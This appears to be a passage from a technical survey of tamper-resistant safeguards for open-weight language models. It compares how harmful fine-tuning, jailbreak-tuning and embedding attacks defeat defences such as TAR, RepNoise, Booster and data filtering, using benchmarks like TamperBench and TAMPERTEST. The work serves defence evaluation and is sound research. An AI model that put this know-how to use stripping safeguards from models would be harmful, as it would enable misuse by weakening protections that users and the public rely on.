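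SpecDef needs no simulated attacks. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, took under 15 seconds. However, it slows training on all data, including harmless data, so it does not meet the trainability condition.

The main theorem is that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training against a broad class of methods that control the convergence rate, including SpecDef. The compute this takes grows only linearly with the size of the model. The attacker, like the defender, can change curvature without changing the model's outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence makes an attack take 10,000 times as many steps and that undoing it makes the model 50% larger. Each step then takes roughly 50% more compute, but the attacker needs only the original number of steps.

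The attacker still needs extra memory and computation for the larger model, and has to understand the defence well enough to undo it. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish a security setting, with determined attackers, from a safety setting, in which developers want to prevent accidental misuse or make safeguards harder to lose. Slowing convergence can be useful in the safety setting because nobody is trying to undo the defence.

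The theorem does not cover every defence, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work should look for methods that do more than control the convergence rate. Nguyen and colleagues cite the result as a limit on defences that change only the spectrum of the weights, and consider it consistent with their argument for plateaus. But a plateau also works by slowing convergence, so adding one is not enough to stop an informed attacker.

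## Testing language-model defences against determined fine-tuning

The attackers in Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' theorem know how the defence works. Most of the failures described so far required only different training settings, not this knowledge. A developer about to release a model needs to know how well its defence withstands the best attack that someone with the weights can find, and a test with fixed settings covers only one attack.

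### What a fair test has to vary

Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights chooses the learning rate, the number of steps, the data, the optimiser, the random seed, and whether to train every weight or only a small set of added ones. Each of these choices has weakened RepNoise, SOPHON or TAR in at least one test.

Qi and colleagues (2024) first made this point forcefully for language models, in a re-evaluation that covered both RepNoise and TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that, for both methods, repeating the attack with other seeds, or changing the training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data, overturned the original papers' conclusions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* because the method was expensive and delicate. They add that Qi and colleagues, and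 separately Che and others, had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models' text disfluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observed that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

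Average results mislead because an attacker can try many settings and needs only one to work. Suppose a defence holds in 90% of attacks with randomly chosen settings. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it holds in all 40 of 40 attempts is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. The relevant figure is therefore the defender's worst outcome over a reasonable search.

But a search for the most harmful outcome may find models that only look harmful. Hossain and colleagues measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. When they maximised this score alone, the chosen attack on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, from 59% to 18%. The test has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but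 may know too little to be of practical help.

A fair test measures the model's capability after each attack, and either sets a minimum capability or reports capability alongside harmfulness. It also runs the same attacks on an undefended model, because a low harmfulness score may only mean that the attack was weak.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* meets most of these requirements. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data. Two others fine-tune it on harmless text, as a developer might do without meaning to weaken its safeguards, and the ninth is the embedding attack. Each fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 training examples and runs for at most 1,024 steps.

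Each pair of model and fine-tuning attack is tested in 40 configurations, which vary the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and the learning rate, which spans a thousandfold range. An attacked model may lose at most a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The embedding attack uses one published setting because it takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

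The search keeps the optimiser and the amount of data fixed. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of both on one Llama model. Allowing two more optimisers did not produce a stronger attack, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. They do not describe repeating configurations with different seeds, so even this search may miss some successful attacks.

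Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, harmfulness averaged 0.82 to 0.85 over the malicious attacks and reached 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case. Jailbreak-tuning, a variant of harmful fine-tuning, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it retrained every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so the choice between full and low-rank fine-tuning made little difference on average once the attacker had tuned the settings.

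Smaller models had somewhat lower harmfulness scores after malicious attacks, but only because they gave poorer answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often. Larger models showed no sign of greater resistance. In a preliminary test with only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Safety training before release had no consistent effect. Post-trained Qwen3 models ended slightly less harmful than their base versions, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 models ended slightly more harmful than theirs.

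Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by the defences' developers. The table compares two of them with the undefended model. The second column gives the average over malicious attacks, as scored by a smaller judge trained to imitate the first judge.

| Model | Harmfulness, worst attack | Harmfulness, average, second judge | Refusals after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
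|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.76 | 10% | about 45% |
| Contrastive | 0.87 | 0.70 | 9–13% | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 38% | 18% |

The contrastive model kept its capability but gave almost no protection against malicious fine-tuning. It protected somewhat better against harmless fine-tuning, after which its harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Three defences left refusal rates after malicious attacks about the same as in the undefended model: representation rerouting, ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model while disturbing its activations.

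TAR resisted better, and the higher refusal rate suggests that part of this resistance was real. But the defence had already cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than half. The model failed to give the requested letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded the content of the answers instead, TAR's score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was in knowledge or reasoning.

TAR also exposes a weakness in the capability limit, which compares the attacked model with the defended one before the attack. On the 560-question test, a tenth of a model's accuracy is 25 questions if it scores 45%, but only about ten for TAR, so a few chance errors can decide whether an attack counts. A defence that ruins a model before release can also pass if the attack does not make the model much worse.

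### A ranking that changed

Hossain and colleagues rated the contrastive method, which they call Triplet, more highly in earlier versions of *TamperBench*. One abstract described it as a leading defence, and another called it "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". The published version drops the claim and concludes that current defences are largely unsuccessful.

The choice of judge may account for part of the difference. The contrastive model is still six points less harmful than the undefended one after malicious attacks when scored by the smaller judge, but both average 0.85 when scored by the main judge. The advantage is small either way, and ranking first among defences can mean little if none of them does much better than no defence.

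The published weights might also have been weaker than their methods usually produce. Hossain and colleagues therefore implemented seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The table gives the main results, averaged over the malicious attacks.

| Defence | What it does before release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Groups harmful activations away from harmless ones | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
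| Booster | Penalises progress made by one simulated harmful step | Same |
| RSN-Tune | Trains selected "safety neurons" on refusals | Same |
| SDD | Trains fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Same |
| TAR | Trains against longer simulated attacks | From 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing activations in chosen layers | At least 0.70, with severe capability loss on both Llama models |
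| CTRL | Rewrites training text to make it more predictable | Same as T-Vaccine |

T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below chance. The capability limit is meaningless for such a model. The CTRL version often copied an answer from the examples in the prompt. Ordinary training on the same data caused the same fault, so the cause may be the data or settings more than the method. T-Vaccine's developers measured usefulness only after harmless fine-tuning, and may not have meant the model to be useful before it.

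A re-implementation can fail because it contains a mistake, so Hossain and colleagues checked most of theirs by reproducing benefits similar to those reported in the original papers. They found no benefit from RSN-Tune with either their own version or the original code.

They also tuned the settings of two defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster lowered the models' harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. After the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. Booster's success on Qwen3-8B could matter to a fine-tuning service that limits training and filters out most harmful examples, but it offers little to the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot do either.

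*TamperBench* does not include RepNoise, so it cannot show whether turning harmful activations into noise works better than grouping or rerouting them. It also tests only whether models refuse, and leaves out defences such as RMU that try to remove knowledge.

### Scoring the whole attack

*TamperBench* reports the most harmful result of a search, which does not show how long a defence delayed the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that covers the whole course of fine-tuning. At step $t$ they multiply safety by capability and then integrate the product over an attack of $T$ steps:

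$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of wrong answers on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The attack lasts 500 steps, with a measurement every 100 steps. The published scores are between 0.145 and 0.358, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed divide the integral by the length of the attack.

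Two hypothetical models both start with a safety of 0.7, end with 0.3, and keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. For both, the product of safety and capability therefore falls from $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ to $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The early model's safety drops within the first 100 steps, and the late model's drops only in the last 100.

| Invented model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
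|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fall | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Late fall | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

If we join the measurements with straight lines, the early model averages 0.30 over the first interval and 0.18 over each of the other four. The integral is $100 \times (0.30 + 4 \times 0.18) = 102$, and dividing by 500 gives 0.204. For the late model, the integral is $100 \times (4 \times 0.42 + 0.30) = 198$, which gives 0.396. A test that used only the first and last measurements would rate the two models equally.

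Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before integrating because both should be high at the same time. Suppose a model has safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.1 in the first half of the attack, and the reverse in the second half. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. Multiplying first gives 0.09 at every moment, which better reflects that the model was never both safe and useful.

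The integral is less suited to measuring what the attacker gains. A third invented model keeps its safety at 0.7, while its capability falls from 0.6 to 0.25 in the first 100 steps and stays there. Its TRI is 0.20, the same as the early model's, although the attacker now has a model that is neither harmful nor useful. Self-destructing defences aim for this outcome. Dahlgren and Muhamed define tamper resistance as requiring that capability survive the attack. This requirement is reasonable for a developer whose users also fine-tune the model, but a defence can stop an attacker without meeting it.

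They tested eleven models with four attacks that retrained every weight. Among the Llama 3 models with published defences, the LAT version scored 0.321 and the rerouted one 0.297. TAR had the lowest score of all eleven, given as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has none of these defences, had the best score, 0.358.

The order of the mid-ranked models means little. Undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.316, only 0.005 below the LAT version, while halving the number of examples per training step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. The LAT version is also built on the older Llama 3, and each measurement uses only 100 questions per test. Rerouting, as Zou and colleagues designed it, interrupts harmful answers, so a test of biology knowledge may not measure its effect.

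TAR's average safety of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of four-option questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. Lack of knowledge alone would not put a model so far below chance, so it is more likely that TAR often failed to give a valid answer, as Hossain and colleagues found it did on MMLU-Pro. A model that guessed on every four-option question would have safety of 0.75, capability of 0.25 and a TRI of 0.19, ranking it above TAR.

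### When the attacker trains for longer

Zloczower and colleagues also follow the whole attack, but they plot harmfulness and capability separately and run the attack for much longer. They first sort fifteen defences by how each is meant to defeat an attacker. Anchoring defences, such as RepNoise and TAR, try to prevent the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction defences, such as SEAM, let harmful learning proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general capability.

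A second classification concerns the training loss. Some defences make safety robust to any small change $\delta$ of the weights or activations, minimising a loss of the form

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes considered, $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ measures refusals and ordinary usefulness together, and $L_c$ measures usefulness alone. Others remove information from harmful activations, train against a simulated attack, or tie progress on harmful data to losses on harmless data.

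Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four approaches assume a limited attacker. If $\Delta$ contains changes of length up to 1, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, training covers only the first 100 steps. Training against a simulated attack also covers only the steps simulated. Activations that carry no information at release can acquire it through later training, and a link between harmful progress and capability loss depends on the released weights, which an attacker can change.

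To test this, they built six defences on each of four chat models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended versions. Each attack trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question–answer pairs for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They tested the model at 21 points in each attack, using 1,000 other harmful questions and 600 general-knowledge and reasoning questions.

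In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative than this count. After three passes over the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference there.

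The table shows four of the runs that ended differently, all at the highest learning rate. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations. VAA disturbs the weights and emphasises the safety examples on which the model does worst. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, trains the model to produce a fixed error word after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
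|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP was meant to make the model collapse, but the model kept most of its capability. VAA on Qwen3-8B came closer to the result a self-destruction defence is meant to produce, although Zloczower and colleagues class VAA as anchoring. The attacked model was partly harmful, and its general accuracy was close to that of guessing on four-option questions.

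VAA on Zephyr-7B is the only clear success. The model lost some of its capability before the attack, when the defence lowered it from 0.664 to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues do not claim that VAA would survive an even longer attack, and Qwen3-8B lost much of its capability under the same method. The success may therefore depend on this combination of method and model.

The results support the advice to test defences over longer attacks, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation that a defence protects a region around the released weights. If it did, harmfulness should stay low until training leaves that region and then rise. But in most defended runs it rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences may have given little protection against this attack from the start. Zloczower and colleagues could have tested the explanation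 more directly by measuring how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise, but they did not.

Each run also used a single seed, and all the attacks used the same dataset. RepNoise, which removes information from harmful activations, is missing here too, and none of the six defences tested works that way. The evidence on how RepNoise withstands longer training comes from the separate re-test by Nguyen and colleagues.

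A real attack can differ from the one a defender expects in its timing, as well as in how long the attacker trains the model. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues divide attacks and defences into those that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and test representative ones on the same models and hardware. In five sets of experiments, they paired attacks and defences from different phases and found that defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

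The same comparison shows why a defended model should be tested alongside an undefended one. Some attacks that had worked on earlier models did not work on newer ones, and one that earlier work reported as almost perfect on larger models failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. If a defence were tested on those models without an undefended comparison, it could appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues also found, in agreement with *TamperBench*, that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples could weaken the safety of instruction-tuned models.

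### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

All these defences start with a model that has already learned what the developer wants to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about hazardous biology before training. If the model never learned this material, a few fine-tuning examples cannot restore it, and the attacker has to supply the knowledge as well as the training. In the terms used for image models, filtering reduces the attacker's head start.

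The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues first searches every document for terms from a list. About 91.6% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter removes every flagged document. A milder version passes some of them to a trained classifier, which keeps those that look harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

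The filtered models scored much lower on WMDP's proxy questions about hazardous biology and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The table compares that attack with the others.

| Evaluation | Safeguard | Largest fine-tuning attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | TAR, biology knowledge | 500 steps in most attacks | Accuracy up to 68%, compared with 70.5% undefended |
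| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals, 21 models | 1,024 steps, 1,350 examples | Worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 for every model |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Refusals and related methods, 72 runs | 3,375 steps, 9,000 examples | Harmfulness higher in every run, by 0.372 on average |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance |

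The number of steps also understates the size of the attack on the filtered models. The attacks in *TamperTest*, which target the same kind of knowledge, run for 500 steps with at most 16,384 tokens per step, or about 8 million tokens in total. The filtered models were fine-tuned on about 37 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering outlasts existing defences applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

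However, the rows measure somewhat different things. A few examples can stop a model from refusing requests, but teaching it a body of technical facts takes many. Filtering works best against the teaching of technical facts. It would do little for requests that draw on ordinary knowledge, such as writing an abusive message, because no developer could remove all the relevant text without making the model useless. TAR's biology safeguard is therefore the fairest comparison in the table, and it failed after far less fine-tuning.

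The 300 million tokens are also only about 0.05% of the number used in pretraining, so a well-funded attacker could fine-tune on far more. The models had modest capabilities, since O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in. Filtering is also impractical for a finished model, because excluding another subject means repeating the pretraining.

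The filtered models lacked certain knowledge in their weights, but they could still use it when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, the rerouting method of Zou and colleagues, helped defend against this, so it complemented filtering. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that attacks needing no training also defeat some safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.
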